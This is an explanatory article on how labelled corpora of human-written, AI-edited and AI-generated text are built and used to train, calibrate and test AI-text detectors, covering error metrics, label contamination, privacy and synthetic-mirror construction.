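# Labelled corpora of human and AI text for training and testing detectors of LLM edits

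## Background: LLM edits, detectors and the labels they learn from

A large language model (LLM) is a program, like the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by predicting one word after another. People use LLMs to write new texts and to correct, shorten, translate or polish existing ones. A detector of LLM edits estimates, from the finished text alone, whether an LLM made such changes, how extensive they were or where they are. Developers train and test these detectors on labelled corpora, which are collections of texts with labels that record how each text was produced. A detector's published error rates depend heavily on which texts are in the corpus and how they were labelled.

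Suppose a hotel guest types this review:

> We stayed two nights in march. Room was small but clean and the lady at the desk let us leave our bags till four, which saved the day because our train was late. Breakfast is nothing special.

If the guest asks a model to fix the mistakes, it might return:

> We stayed two nights in March. The room was small but clean, and the lady at the desk let us leave our bags until four, which helped a lot because our train was late. Breakfast was nothing special.

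The model has corrected the capitals, added an article and a comma, and swapped two words. If the guest asks for something that sounds better, the result might be:

> Our two-night stay in March offered a compact yet spotless room and genuinely thoughtful service. When our train was delayed, the receptionist kindly stored our luggage until four, turning a potential headache into a relaxed afternoon. Breakfast, while adequate, was unremarkable.

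The guest's original is human-written text, meaning that a person composed and revised it without a language model. The other two versions are AI-edited text, meaning that a model changed a human draft. The draft is the source text, and the change is the LLM edit. If the guest had instead typed "write a review of a small, clean hotel with helpful staff" and pasted the answer, the review would have been AI-generated text, which has no human draft.

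By these definitions the polished review is AI-edited, although it keeps hardly any of the guest's phrasing and the model invented the relaxed afternoon. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025), a study from the detection company Pangram Labs, explains why such texts are hard to label. If a person writes one paragraph and a model writes the next, each word has one author. But when a model paraphrases a person's paragraph, the ideas are the person's and the wording is the model's throughout, so no single word can be assigned to either. The study therefore gives the whole text an edit magnitude, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far it has moved from its source text. In the training labels, a text with only an added comma still counts as human-written, and the most thorough rewrites count as AI-generated.

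*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) gives OpenAI's figures on how often people ask for edits. The study sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on the consumer plans, mostly from May 2024 to June 2025, and used a language model to sort the messages by topic. Writing accounted for 24% of all use by July 2025 and for about 40% of work-related messages. About two thirds of the writing messages asked ChatGPT to change text that the user supplied. These requests include translations, summaries and criticism as well as polishing, and some of them leave the user's own sentences unchanged.

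Whether AI edited a text or generated it can matter a good deal to the person named as its author. In August 2026 Pangram's detector flagged a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller as 100% AI-generated. Druckenmiller replied, "Of course I used AI", and the newspaper's opinion editor defended the piece as his genuine opinion. *IdeaLens* (Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues, 2026) notes that the editor offered no evidence from the writing process, such as chat logs, so outsiders cannot tell whether there was a human draft. The flag does not show that there wasn't one, because Pangram also flags human essays that a model has edited. When Rajendhran and colleagues reduced the labels of Pangram 4, a recent version, to flagged or not flagged, it flagged 54.6% of a set of human essays after a model had made only minor corrections, and 94.3% after a model had rewritten them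 with their content intact.

### Two kinds of detector

One kind of detector measures how predictable a text is to a language model. An LLM gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), so anybody can run a finished text through the model and read off the probability of each token that actually came. The usual summary is the log-perplexity, the average surprise per token:

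log-perplexity = −(1/L) × Σ log p(token i, given the tokens before it)

Here L is the number of tokens. Four tokens with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 give a log-perplexity of 1.04. If one of the 1/4 probabilities drops to 1/100 because the writer chose an odd word, the log-perplexity rises to 1.84. People choose odd words more often than models do, so a low value suggests that a model wrote the text.

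A detector has to classify a text without its prompt. For *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The answer is predictable given the prompt but seems bizarre without it, and its log-perplexity of 2.20 was well above the average for human writing. Their detector, Binoculars, divides log-perplexity by cross-perplexity, which measures how surprising one model's predictions for the same text are to a closely related model. A strange topic raises both numbers, so the ratio stays fairly steady. Binoculars correctly flagged the capybara text, which scored 0.73, below the threshold of 0.901.

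The other kind of detector is a classifier that developers train on labelled examples. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, built a very simple one. They described each text by 14 measurable features, among them the variety of its vocabulary, its sentence length and its share of punctuation, and fitted this formula:

probability of AI = σ(β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₄x₁₄)

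The x's are the features, the β's are their weights, and σ converts the weighted sum to a number between 0 and 1. Training means finding the weights that best reproduce the labels. In most of their tests, this method distinguished human-written from AI-generated text with over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 79% on texts from one model, GPT-OSS 120B. Most current classifiers don't use hand-picked features. Thai and colleagues further trained a 24-billion-parameter language model on labelled texts, so that it learned its own cues.

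A classifier can only learn differences that appear in its training examples. Shan and colleagues found that AI-generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human writing and higher entropy, meaning its word use is spread more evenly. AI-edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than its source text, and its entropy was lower. Because generation and editing shift entropy in opposite directions, a classifier trained on AI-generated but not AI-edited text may rely on the wrong differences when it classifies an edited draft.

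Predictability detectors need labelled text, even though developers often call them "zero-shot" or "training-free". A score of 0.73 means nothing until somebody has scored texts of known origin and chosen a threshold. Detectors flag texts that score above the threshold (for Binoculars, below it). Hans and colleagues took the Binoculars threshold of 0.901 from reference datasets. *DWT-Fusion* (2026), which presents another training-free detector, uses labelled texts to decide whether high or low scores indicate LLM text, and to set the threshold. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a test of detectors on Kazakh, sets the thresholds of its zero-shot detectors on human passages from the training data.

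An experiment by Thai and colleagues with Fast-DetectGPT, another predictability detector, shows how much the labels matter. They grouped the AI-edited texts in two ways, without changing the detector or its scores. When they counted AI-edited texts with AI-generated ones, they arrived at a threshold of 0.009, and accuracy was 69.1%. When they counted them with human-written texts, the threshold was 0.889 and accuracy was 90.6%.

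### Counting the errors

At any threshold, a detector will wrongly flag some texts and miss others that it should flag. The invented counts below are for a detector meant to flag any use of AI, tested on 2,000 texts.

| Class of text | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| AI-edited | 320 | 180 | 500 |
| AI-generated | 480 | 20 | 500 |

The false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The false negative rate is the share of AI-edited or AI-generated texts that it misses, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. The detector misses 36% of the edited texts but only 4% of the generated ones, so it would have a lower false negative rate on a corpus with a smaller share of edited texts.

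Precision is the share of flags that are right, here 800 of 820, or 97.6%. It depends on both the detector and the mix of texts, and it drops sharply where AI use is rare. Recall is the share of AI texts that the detector catches, here 80%. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.88 here.

If a teacher allows AI editing and forbids only AI generation, the 320 flags on edited texts become mistakes, and precision falls from 97.6% to 58.5% though the detector is unchanged. *SnapJudge* (2026), a detector for mathematical papers that sorts texts into the three classes, deals with this in its public demo by grouping AI-polished text with human-written text and reporting only text judged AI-generated as AI.

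Researchers score detectors that sort texts into three classes by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. Thai and colleagues' best model had a macro-F1 of 90.4%, with F1 scores of 90.4% on human-written, 94.1% on AI-generated and 86.8% on AI-edited text. They also adapted older detectors to three classes by giving them two thresholds, and one of these, Binoculars, scored 37.4% on AI-edited text. In *MixDetect*, Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026) have since reported a macro-F1 of 91.6% for a detector trained on texts from the same corpus.

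These averages can hide a failure on one class. In *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026), a smaller EditLens model with 3 billion parameters gets a macro-F1 of 0.438 on that corpus but an F1 of zero on AI-generated text, meaning it classified none of that text correctly. Because the larger model did well on the same class, a badly placed upper threshold seems a likelier explanation than an inability to recognise generated text, though the difference in size may play a part.

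AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on choosing a threshold. The curve plots the share of AI texts caught against the share of human texts flagged at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text gets a more AI-like score than a randomly chosen human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation.

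A detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. If 1% of human texts score as more AI-like than every AI text, and the rest score as less AI-like than every AI text, the AUROC is 0.99, but the detector can't catch any AI text without also flagging that 1%. Hans and colleagues found that AUROC is often uncorrelated with performance at false positive rates below 1%. They argue that AUROC and F1 are not enough on their own when the main harm is a false accusation, so they report the share of AI texts a detector catches when it flags at most 0.01% of human texts.

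### Three jobs for a corpus

Developers need separate texts to train a classifier, to set its threshold (a step called calibration) and to measure its errors. Rajendhran and colleagues divided about a million web documents into roughly 842,000 for training, 80,000 for calibration and 50,000 for testing. The remaining 30,000 or so formed a validation set, which developers use to compare versions of a model while building it. All 80,000 calibration documents are labelled human, because the false positive rate depends only on human-written texts. To aim for a rate of 1%, the team sets the threshold so that about 800 of these documents score above it.

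Stricter targets for the false positive rate need far more human text. *SnapJudge* uses a rate of 0.005%, or one text in 20,000, so with a calibration pool of 20,000 human texts, the threshold would depend on a single text.

The calibration texts must be new to the classifier. A classifier can partly memorise its training examples, so a human text it was trained on tends to get a lower AI score than a new one. A threshold set on such texts will be too low, and the detector will wrongly flag more people than its developers stated. The test texts must also be new, or the results will reflect a threshold fitted to the quirks of that particular sample. Any overlap between the sets is leakage, which makes the detector look more accurate than it is.

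Researchers sometimes calibrate detectors on the test data. In its main comparison, *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) uses the test results to set each detector's threshold for a 5% false positive rate. This is a fair way to rank detectors, but people who use them can't do the same because they have to set the threshold before they know the correct labels.

Even with clean calibration, a detector's false positive rate can vary around its target. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) describes an experiment with a plain log-likelihood score, 10-token texts and a target rate of 5%. Over 300 random splits of the documents, the false positive rate averaged 4.97%, with a central 95% range of 3.57% to 6.69%.

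Errors are much larger when the calibration texts differ from the texts the detector is later used on. In the same work, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate on 200-token texts, Binoculars had a false positive rate of 29% on 10-token texts, while the log-likelihood score had a rate of 1%. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* also tests eight detectors whose thresholds were set in advance using the same 2,000 human and 2,000 AI texts. Each detector flagged between 4.75% and 5% of those human texts. With the same thresholds on another benchmark, DetectRL-X, their false positive rates ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%.

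## Which text can safely be labelled human

A measured false positive rate is only as accurate as the labels on the human texts behind it. Developers did not watch anybody write most of those texts, so they usually rely on a text's age as evidence that no language model was used. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and most developers treat text from before that date as human-written.

### Text from before ChatGPT

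Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) give good evidence for this rule in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*. They ran GPTZero, a commercial detector, on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme from 2020 to 2025. The 2022 deadline fell one day after ChatGPT's release, so hardly any applicants could have used it in 2020, 2021 or 2022. GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from those three years. It would have flagged more if it often mistook human essays for AI, or if many applicants had used earlier models that it recognises.

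The date rule is cheap and works on any number of texts. Thai and colleagues say their corpus, which has 60,000 training examples, cost about $530 to make. They took all their human texts from existing collections, and researchers across the field use the same few collections.

| Collection | Contents | What it over-represents |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Google reviews | Customers' reviews of products and places | Short, informal opinions from people pleased or annoyed enough to post |
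| XSum | BBC news articles | One broadcaster's house style, in British English |
| CNN/DailyMail | News from an American broadcaster and a British newspaper | Professionally edited reports full of names and quotations |
| WritingPrompts | Stories that Reddit users wrote from a short premise | Amateur fiction, much of it fantasy and science fiction |
| Enron email | Messages of about 150 people at a failed American energy company | Managers' office email from around 2000 |
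| Older Wikipedia | Encyclopedia articles | Impersonal prose that many people have revised |
| Older arXiv | Abstracts of research papers | Physics, mathematics and computer science |

Thai and colleagues trained on the reviews, the stories, both news collections and educational web pages, and held out the Enron email as an unseen genre. DetectRL, a widely used benchmark, has 2,800 human texts from each of four sources. *Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) lists them as XSum, WritingPrompts, Yelp reviews and arXiv abstracts from 2002 to 2017. A benchmark from November 2026, *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship*, still uses 600 news articles from XSum and 599 five-sentence stories from ROCStories, a 2016 collection.

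Student writing needs other sources. *Limits of LLM Text Detectors in Education* (2025) introduces GEDE, a corpus with 916 human essays from three older collections. One is a set of argumentative essays published in 2017. Another, PERSUADE 2.0, contains essays by American pupils in grades 6 to 12, and the third contains British university coursework from before 2004. Private messages, job applications and everyday documents from most workplaces are largely missing from all these sources because people seldom publish them.

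Old text also needs cleaning. *HACo-Det* (2025) reports that a manual check of its raw human texts found unusable material in every source, including stories with readers' comments mixed in, Wikipedia pages that were mostly lists, papers full of formulas, and stray HTML tags. If only the human texts contain such material, a classifier can score well by detecting HTML tags. It can also learn to tell old text from new if all the human examples are old and all the AI examples are new.

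### Where the date is not enough

Language models were writing publicly available text well before ChatGPT. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 in November 2019, and one Reddit forum of that period consisted entirely of posts by GPT-2 bots. Selected customers could use GPT-3 from June 2020, and OpenAI dropped the waiting list in November 2021. A web page from early 2022 could therefore contain marketing copy written by GPT-3. Such text was probably rare compared with what came later, but it would have been concentrated in places such as product pages and low-quality websites. A stricter cutoff at the end of 2018 avoids this problem, but it leaves only texts that are at least eight years old. XSum, CNN/DailyMail, WritingPrompts and the Enron emails all meet it.

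Machine translation is harder to exclude from a corpus by date. Google moved its translation service to neural networks in 2016, and such systems, like LLMs, produce a sentence one piece at a time. Even if a person wrote the original, a machine chose the words of the translation. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, pooled 24 public datasets containing 11,689 texts labelled human. To measure false positives, they dropped all 2,002 non-English texts (17%) because they suspected that machine translation had affected some of them, and did not try to judge each one. This gives a cleaner set, but the false positive rates they measured on it apply only to English.

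If a team deletes only the "human" texts that a detector flags, that detector's false positive rate will fall whether the flags were right or wrong. The team can avoid this by choosing its exclusion rule before it runs the detector.

Grammar checkers make the human label ambiguous. A spelling checker that compares words with a dictionary is not a language model, and few people would object to calling text checked this way human-written. But Gmail has offered to complete people's sentences since 2018, and Grammarly, which began as a grammar checker, now also rewrites whole passages with an LLM. A writer who truthfully says "I only used Grammarly" may have accepted two commas or a complete rewrite. Thai and colleagues applied nine of Grammarly's standard AI edits to human texts, which gave them 1,768 samples. "Fix any mistakes" made the smallest changes, while "Summarize this" and "Make it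 more detailed" made some of the largest. A lightly corrected text can still count as human under the team's labels, which allow tiny changes, but not in a corpus whose human label means no AI at all.

Finally, somebody may have revised an old page without changing its date. A shop can rewrite a 2019 product description with an LLM in 2025, and arXiv shows the latest version of a paper by default, even if the first version is years older. Desai and colleagues found web snippets from before 2022 with AI-written summaries appended. The date on which somebody saved a copy is safer evidence. The web collection C4, for example, comes from a crawl in April 2019, so it contains no later revisions. Wikipedia keeps past versions of its articles, so developers can take the text as it stood on a chosen day.

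### Human text from after ChatGPT

A corpus that stops in 2022 cannot show how often a detector flags text that people write today. Developers who want recent human text need evidence other than its date that a person wrote it, and the evidence that is easiest to get is weak.

One option is to assume that ordinary published text is human. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) does this with research abstracts, including some from 2023 to 2025, but warns that nobody knows which of these authors had help from AI. It rightly calls the results for those years "flag rates, not confirmed false positives". Another option is to rely on the submitter's identity. *AgenTag* (2026) tests this on pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) and finds explicit signs of AI authorship in at least 5% of the "human" class. That figure is for code, not prose, and it doesn't count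 people who used AI without disclosing it.

A developer could also use one detector to choose the human texts for testing another. In a test by Desai and colleagues, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon flagged as AI 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that the detector Pangram 4.1 had labelled human. Gemini may have flagged human articles by mistake, or Pangram may have missed AI articles. There is no way to tell without a record of how the journalists wrote them.

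A signed declaration alone is poor evidence that a person wrote a text without AI. Applicants in the study by Isley and colleagues had to sign a statement that they had received no prohibited help, and from 2023 the statement also ruled out generative AI. In the 2025 cycle, GPTZero still flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants as mainly AI-written. False flags can hardly explain this, because GPTZero flagged very few essays from before ChatGPT. The true share who broke the rule is probably higher, since the researchers counted only high-confidence flags and left out lighter uses of AI. These applicants had a strong reason to cheat, and the admissions office did not run a detector. Volunteers who gain nothing from a better essay may be more honest.

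Commissioning text from paid writers gives the developer control over the topic and the instructions, but it also gives the writers a reason to finish quickly. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk used LLMs to summarise research abstracts when the instructions did not forbid it.

A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), tested what happens when somebody does. It paid 720 workers on another platform, Prolific, £10 an hour for a similar task, and estimated their use of LLMs with a classifier:

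| Instruction and obstacle | Estimated LLM use |
|---|---|
| No request, no obstacle | 27.6% |
| Direct request not to use LLMs | 24.0% |
| Direct request, with the source shown as an image | 15.9% |
| Direct request, with copying and pasting disabled | 15.8% |

Asking workers not to use a model helped a little, and making a model inconvenient to use helped more, but even under the strictest conditions about one summary in six was suspected of LLM use. Strict checks, such as an impossibly short completion time or leftover text from ChatGPT's interface, caught 31 workers, and only 11 of them admitted using an LLM when asked afterwards. The experiment dates from July 2023, and showing the source text as an image is a much weaker obstacle now that ordinary chatbots can read images.

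The direct request also had a side effect. Among summaries that the classifier judged human, those by workers who received the request kept 6.2% fewer of the source's important keywords. Texts collected this way might be more often human-written, but also less careful, than the writing a detector will be used on.

Warning writers about a detector does not seem to reduce copying from a chatbot much either. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026) gave writers a chatbot and told some of them that their text would be scanned for AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the word-for-word match between a submission and a chatbot answer averaged 0.953 for the warned writers and 0.978 for the others.

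**Keystroke and revision logs** show how a text was written, which the finished text cannot. Even a simple record of copying is useful. In an earlier run with 168 workers, Veselovsky and colleagues' classifier flagged 55% of summaries as AI text when the worker had copied something, and 9% when the worker had not.

Typing rhythm can reveal a person who retypes an AI answer. People who are composing tend to pause while they plan a difficult passage, whereas people who are copying already have the words in front of them. *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* (2026), by Condrey of the company Writerslogic, used datasets with over 136 million keystroke events to correlate the complexity of the content with the time between keys. The correlation was 0.35 to 0.55 for people composing and below 0.15 for people copying. Earlier, *Test Security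 in Remote Testing Age* (2024) cited accuracies for separating copied from original writing of above 95% in a controlled experiment and above 90% in large-scale tests.

Suppose that 1,000 people write for a corpus, 100 of them copy from a chatbot, and a log-based check is right 95% of the time for both groups. The check removes 95 of the copyists, but also 45 of the 900 honest writers, because they happen to type like copyists. That leaves 855 honest texts and 5 copied ones, so the share of wrong labels drops from 10% to about 0.6%. The check works less well on people who rephrase an AI draft, since they are composing sentences.

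**Supervised writing.** The strongest evidence that a text is human comes from supervising people as they write it by hand or on offline computers, as examinations already do. This is expensive and produces a narrow range of writing, since a timed essay is unlike a report that somebody revises for a week. At £10 an hour and half an hour per text, 20,000 texts would cost £100,000 in writers' pay, before rooms and supervisors. A sensible compromise is to train on old text and spend the money on a smaller supervised set for testing. Such a set can reveal a false positive rate of several per cent, but it is too small to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

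### What wrong labels do to the results

If 5% of the "human" test texts are really AI-edited and a perfect detector flags every one, its measured false positive rate is 5%. Its true rate is zero. More generally:

measured false positive rate = (1 − c) × f + c × r

Here c is the share of human-labelled texts that are actually AI-edited or AI-generated, f is the detector's false positive rate on texts that are actually human, and r is the share of the mislabelled texts that the detector flags.

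Mislabelled texts in the human set can lead someone choosing a detector by its published false positive rate to pick the worse one. If the mislabelled share, c, is 5%, a weak detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts and catches 20% of the mislabelled ones has a measured rate of 0.95% + 1%, or 1.95%. A better detector that wrongly flags only 0.1% of human texts and catches 95% of the mislabelled ones has a measured rate of about 4.8%.

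The same formula shows when a human set is probably clean. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts from RAID, a large benchmark of abstracts, Wikipedia pages, Reddit posts and news, and neither flagged any. With only 200 texts, the true flag rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. Pangram 4.1 also flagged none of the 9,687 English texts that Desai and colleagues kept, which lowers the limit to about 0.03%. That set can't contain much AI text of the kind Pangram reliably catches, but it could still contain light edits or old GPT-2 output that Pangram misses.

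Mistakes in assembling a corpus can do far more damage than a few dishonest writers. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) found that two of DetectRL's ready-made splits had wrong labels, and went back to the raw corpus. In their appendix, they count 336 machine texts among the 1,008 test records labelled human, and 10,847 among 32,574 in the training data, though their main text describes the opposite error, human text labelled as machine. On the appendix's count, a perfect detector would have a measured false positive rate of 33% on that test set.

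AI-edited texts mislabelled as human in the calibration set push a detector's threshold too high. For example, 50 of 1,000 calibration texts labelled human might be AI-edited, and the detector might score all 50 higher than any real human text. To reach a false positive rate of 1%, the developer sets the threshold so that the detector flags ten of the 1,000 texts. All ten are AI-edited, and the other 40 AI-edited texts fall below the threshold. In use, the detector will flag no human writers and miss about 80% of similar edits, while its developer believes that it flags 1% of human texts.

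In training, a classifier treats wrong labels as if they were right, so errors do more harm when they are concentrated in one kind of text than when they are scattered. Suppose the training data contain 500 lightly polished texts that look much alike. If 450 are labelled correctly and 50 are labelled human, the best fit to the labels is a 90% probability of AI, which does little harm at an ordinary threshold. If 250 are labelled correctly and 250 are labelled human, the best fit is 50%, and the classifier can only guess. If every example of some kind of text is wrongly labelled human, as with GPT-3 marketing copy in a corpus whose texts labelled AI all come from newer models, the classifier learns that such text is human.

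AI text mislabelled as human mainly makes a detector miss AI text if it is in the training set, and makes the detector's false positive rate look too high if it is in the test set. The two errors can hide each other when a developer splits one faulty corpus into training and test sets. The classifier learns to call the mislabelled texts human, which matches the test labels, so the measured false positive rate looks very low.

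The AI text in a corpus can also be flawed, for example when it retains chatbot phrases. *Sure! Here's a short and concise title for your paper* (2025), whose title imitates such phrases, compares classifiers trained on cleaned and uncleaned data. On human texts altered to exploit this flaw, accuracy was 12.1% for the classifier trained on uncleaned data and 97.1% for the one trained on cleaned data. The labels were correct, so these figures do not measure the effect of wrong labels, but they show how heavily a classifier can rely on a flaw in its examples.

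### Consent, licences and privacy

The texts with the best evidence of human authorship are often ones that developers cannot share. Admissions essays contain life histories, examination scripts belong to a school or testing body, and company email contains other people's private information. The Enron emails are available only because the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission made them public, not because the employees who wrote them volunteered them. Researchers still use these emails from around 2000 partly because no equally open alternative exists.

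News articles may be public, but their publishers hold the copyright, so some corpus makers release links and a download script instead of the text. Links stop working, and a page may change before somebody downloads it, in which case its date may no longer be good evidence that a human wrote the text. Reviews and forum posts are subject to the host site's terms, and their authors never agreed to have them used to train detectors. For *LLMTrace*, Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025) gathered English and Russian texts in nine genres from existing open collections and filtered them automatically, but they warn that personal information may remain in text from the web.

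Removing names no longer gives much protection. With approval from an ethics board, Desai and colleagues tested whether Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote unpublished, anonymous expert reviews for a 2020 machine-learning conference. From the text of a single review, the model named the right author for 55% of about 15,000 reviews. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users. People with little writing online were much harder to identify. Rewriting a text with AI hides its author only partly, and the result can no longer be labelled human.

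Keystroke logs add a privacy risk, because typing rhythm can identify a person. Condrey's system stores only key timings, rounded to five-millisecond steps. Commissioned writers can agree in advance to let both the text and the log be published. If they agree only to the research, a developer can keep the texts private and run other people's detectors on them, but outsiders have to trust the labels without seeing the evidence.

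## How the AI-generated and AI-edited samples are made

Developers make the AI-generated and AI-edited texts in a labelled corpus with scripts that send prompts to language models, so they usually know where each one came from. The difficulty is that a classifier can use any difference between the human and AI texts to tell them apart, even one unrelated to how models write.

### Synthetic mirrors

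Suppose a developer has 10,000 hotel reviews from before ChatGPT and asks a model for 10,000 more. The human reviews average 40 words and often complain about parking. The model's reviews average 150 words, and most praise seaside resorts. A classifier can separate the two sets well just by counting words, but it will miss a 40-word AI review about parking.

*Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (Emi and Spero, 2024) describes Pangram's remedy. For each human text, a model writes a synthetic mirror, an AI-generated text that matches the human one in topic, genre and length. To mirror the hotel guest's review, a script would fill in a template that asks for a three-star review of that hotel in about 37 words. An essay has no star rating, so the script first asks the model to give the human essay a title, then asks for a new essay with that title and about the same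 length.

Other prompts give the model the first sentences of the human text and ask it to continue. The model tends to keep the writer's style, which makes the generated text harder to tell from the original. But if the model repeats those sentences as instructed, a text labelled AI-generated begins with human writing.

Mirrors also need cleaning, because models tend to begin with a remark such as "Sure, here is an essay". Emi and Spero tell the model to leave out titles and comments, and filter out the remarks that appear anyway.

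A mirror can't match its human text in every respect. The mirror of a 2015 review comes from a much newer model, so the age of the language can still help tell the two apart. The guest's typing mistakes usually disappear, and the model has to invent the details of the stay. Length matches only approximately. In the corpus that Thai and colleagues built for EditLens, the human training texts average 330 words and the mirrors 303.

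Emi and Spero also use mirrors to reduce false positives. They train a first classifier on 360,000 texts, run it on millions of other human texts and collect those it wrongly flags. They add a sample of these to the training set, each with a new mirror, and train again. Without the mirrors, the classifier might learn that everything on those topics is human. On human texts not used in this process, the false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%. These are the company's own figures, and all the texts date from 2021 or earlier.

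### The EditLens corpus

Thai and colleagues combined mirrors with AI-edited texts. Three of the four authors work for Pangram, and they used this corpus to show that their new detector outperforms its competitors. They released the data, so others can check the work and build on it.

The human texts run from 75 to 799 words. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a counterpart to each one, called a mirror. The same three models were also told to edit human drafts. The training set has 60,000 texts, of which 18,810 are human-written, 18,809 AI-generated and 22,381 AI-edited. Another 6,000 texts are for testing and 2,400 for validation. The roughly 47,000 AI-generated and AI-edited texts cost about $530 in total, or a little over one cent each.

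The editing instructions come from a list of 303 prompts. People wrote 29 of them, and the other 274 came from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

| Kind of edit | Prompts | Share of training edits | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone and style | 84 | 28.9% | "Make this more formal" |
| Adding detail | 59 | 18.5% | "Make this more descriptive" |
| Fluency and flow | 30 | 10.3% | "Make the sentences flow better" |
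| Structure | 26 | 9.4% | "Put the most important stuff first" |
| Concision | 32 | 9.1% | "Remove any filler words" |
| General improvement | 22 | 9.0% | "Make this an A paper" |
| Paraphrasing | 26 | 7.5% | "Say this in a new way" |
| Clarity and precision | 18 | 5.5% | "Emphasize the key points" |
| Grammar and mechanics | 6 | 1.8% | "Make my grammar sound better" |

This list leans heavily towards big changes. Proofreading is surely one of the most common requests people make of a model, yet it accounts for less than 2% of the training edits and about 3% of the test edits. This mix affects any average error rate. If a detector missed 70% of grammar corrections and 10% of all other edits, it would miss about 12% of the edits in a test set with this mix, but 40% if half of the edits were grammar corrections.

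Some of the prompts for adding detail, such as "Include expert opinions or research findings", also call for information the model doesn't have. If the draft contains no such opinions or findings, the model has to make them up, and the result will usually still count as an edit of a human draft.

Thai and colleagues used 242 of the prompts for training, 30 for validation and 31 for testing, to keep a detector from just learning the effects of particular instructions. But prompts in different sets can be close in meaning. For example, "Rewrite all of this in different words" is a training prompt, and "Rewrite this in different words while keeping the same meaning" is a test prompt. A good test result therefore shows that a detector can handle new wordings of familiar requests, but is weaker evidence that it can handle unfamiliar requests.

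Two further test sets are harder. One has 3,000 examples with text that Llama 3.3 70B wrote or edited, and the training data contains no text from that model. The other uses the held-out Enron emails as source texts. The team's detector did somewhat worse on both, and the drop was larger on the Llama set.

*Show, Don't TELL* (2026) builds on the EditLens corpus to make a dataset for detectors that explain their decisions, and Shan and colleagues took their editing prompts from the EditLens test set. Reuse makes results easier to compare, but it spreads the quirks of one list of prompts across several studies that look independent. The editing model also affects word choice. In the texts that Shan and colleagues had three open models edit, "notably" appears 27 times as often as in human text and "consequently" about 21 times as often. A classifier trained on those edits may learn to recognise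 words overused by three models that few people use for everyday editing.

### Recipes for other purposes

EditLens is about how much a model changed a draft. A teacher may also want to know which paragraph to ask a pupil about, which requires a corpus that records where the AI text begins and ends. Tolstykh and colleagues built part of LLMTrace for this purpose. This part has 79,342 texts, about 27,700 of which mix human and AI writing, and it marks the first and last character of every AI passage.

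The mixed texts were made in three ways. For some, a script deleted random sentences from human texts and had a model fill the gaps. For others, the script gave a model the beginning of a human text to continue. For a smaller set, people edited AI-generated texts by hand, and software compared each result with the original to find the passages that remained. The labels for this set therefore don't depend on anyone's judgment of which parts were AI. Filling gaps gives equally exact labels, but it represents real use poorly, since hardly anyone deletes a random sentence and asks a chatbot to replace it.

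The rest of LLMTrace has about 249,000 English and 340,000 Russian texts, each labelled human or AI. Models wrote new texts from human ones, shortened or expanded human texts, or restyled earlier model output. All of these are labelled AI. A human article that a model has simplified therefore counts as AI in LLMTrace, but would usually count as AI-edited in EditLens. Merging the two corpora without changing the labels will give a classifier conflicting labels for the same kind of text.

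Most corpora give the model only an instruction, but a person who wants to avoid detection can also paste in some human writing and ask for more in the same style. RAID left such prompts out as unrealistic. Thorat and Caines (2025), in *DACTYL*, thought this left a gap that people could exploit, and built a corpus of text generated from examples. They showed eleven models five human tweets before asking for a new one, and a single human example in each of the other five genres (reviews, abstracts, news, student essays and stories). Many existing detectors did badly on the resulting text.

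In an earlier corpus, 40% of the AI-generated Yelp reviews were positive but only 30% of the human ones were, so a classifier could have used positive sentiment as a sign of AI. To prevent this, Thorat and Caines asked for equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. They also took the example tweets for each part of their corpus from the human tweets in that same part, so that no training tweet could influence a test tweet.

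The human tweets in DACTYL came from Russian troll accounts, and the models often refused to imitate the nastier ones, a problem that mirroring doesn't solve. Thorat and Caines therefore removed toxic tweets from the human set, which shrank from 86,000 to about 71,000. The remaining human tweets are milder than the original set.

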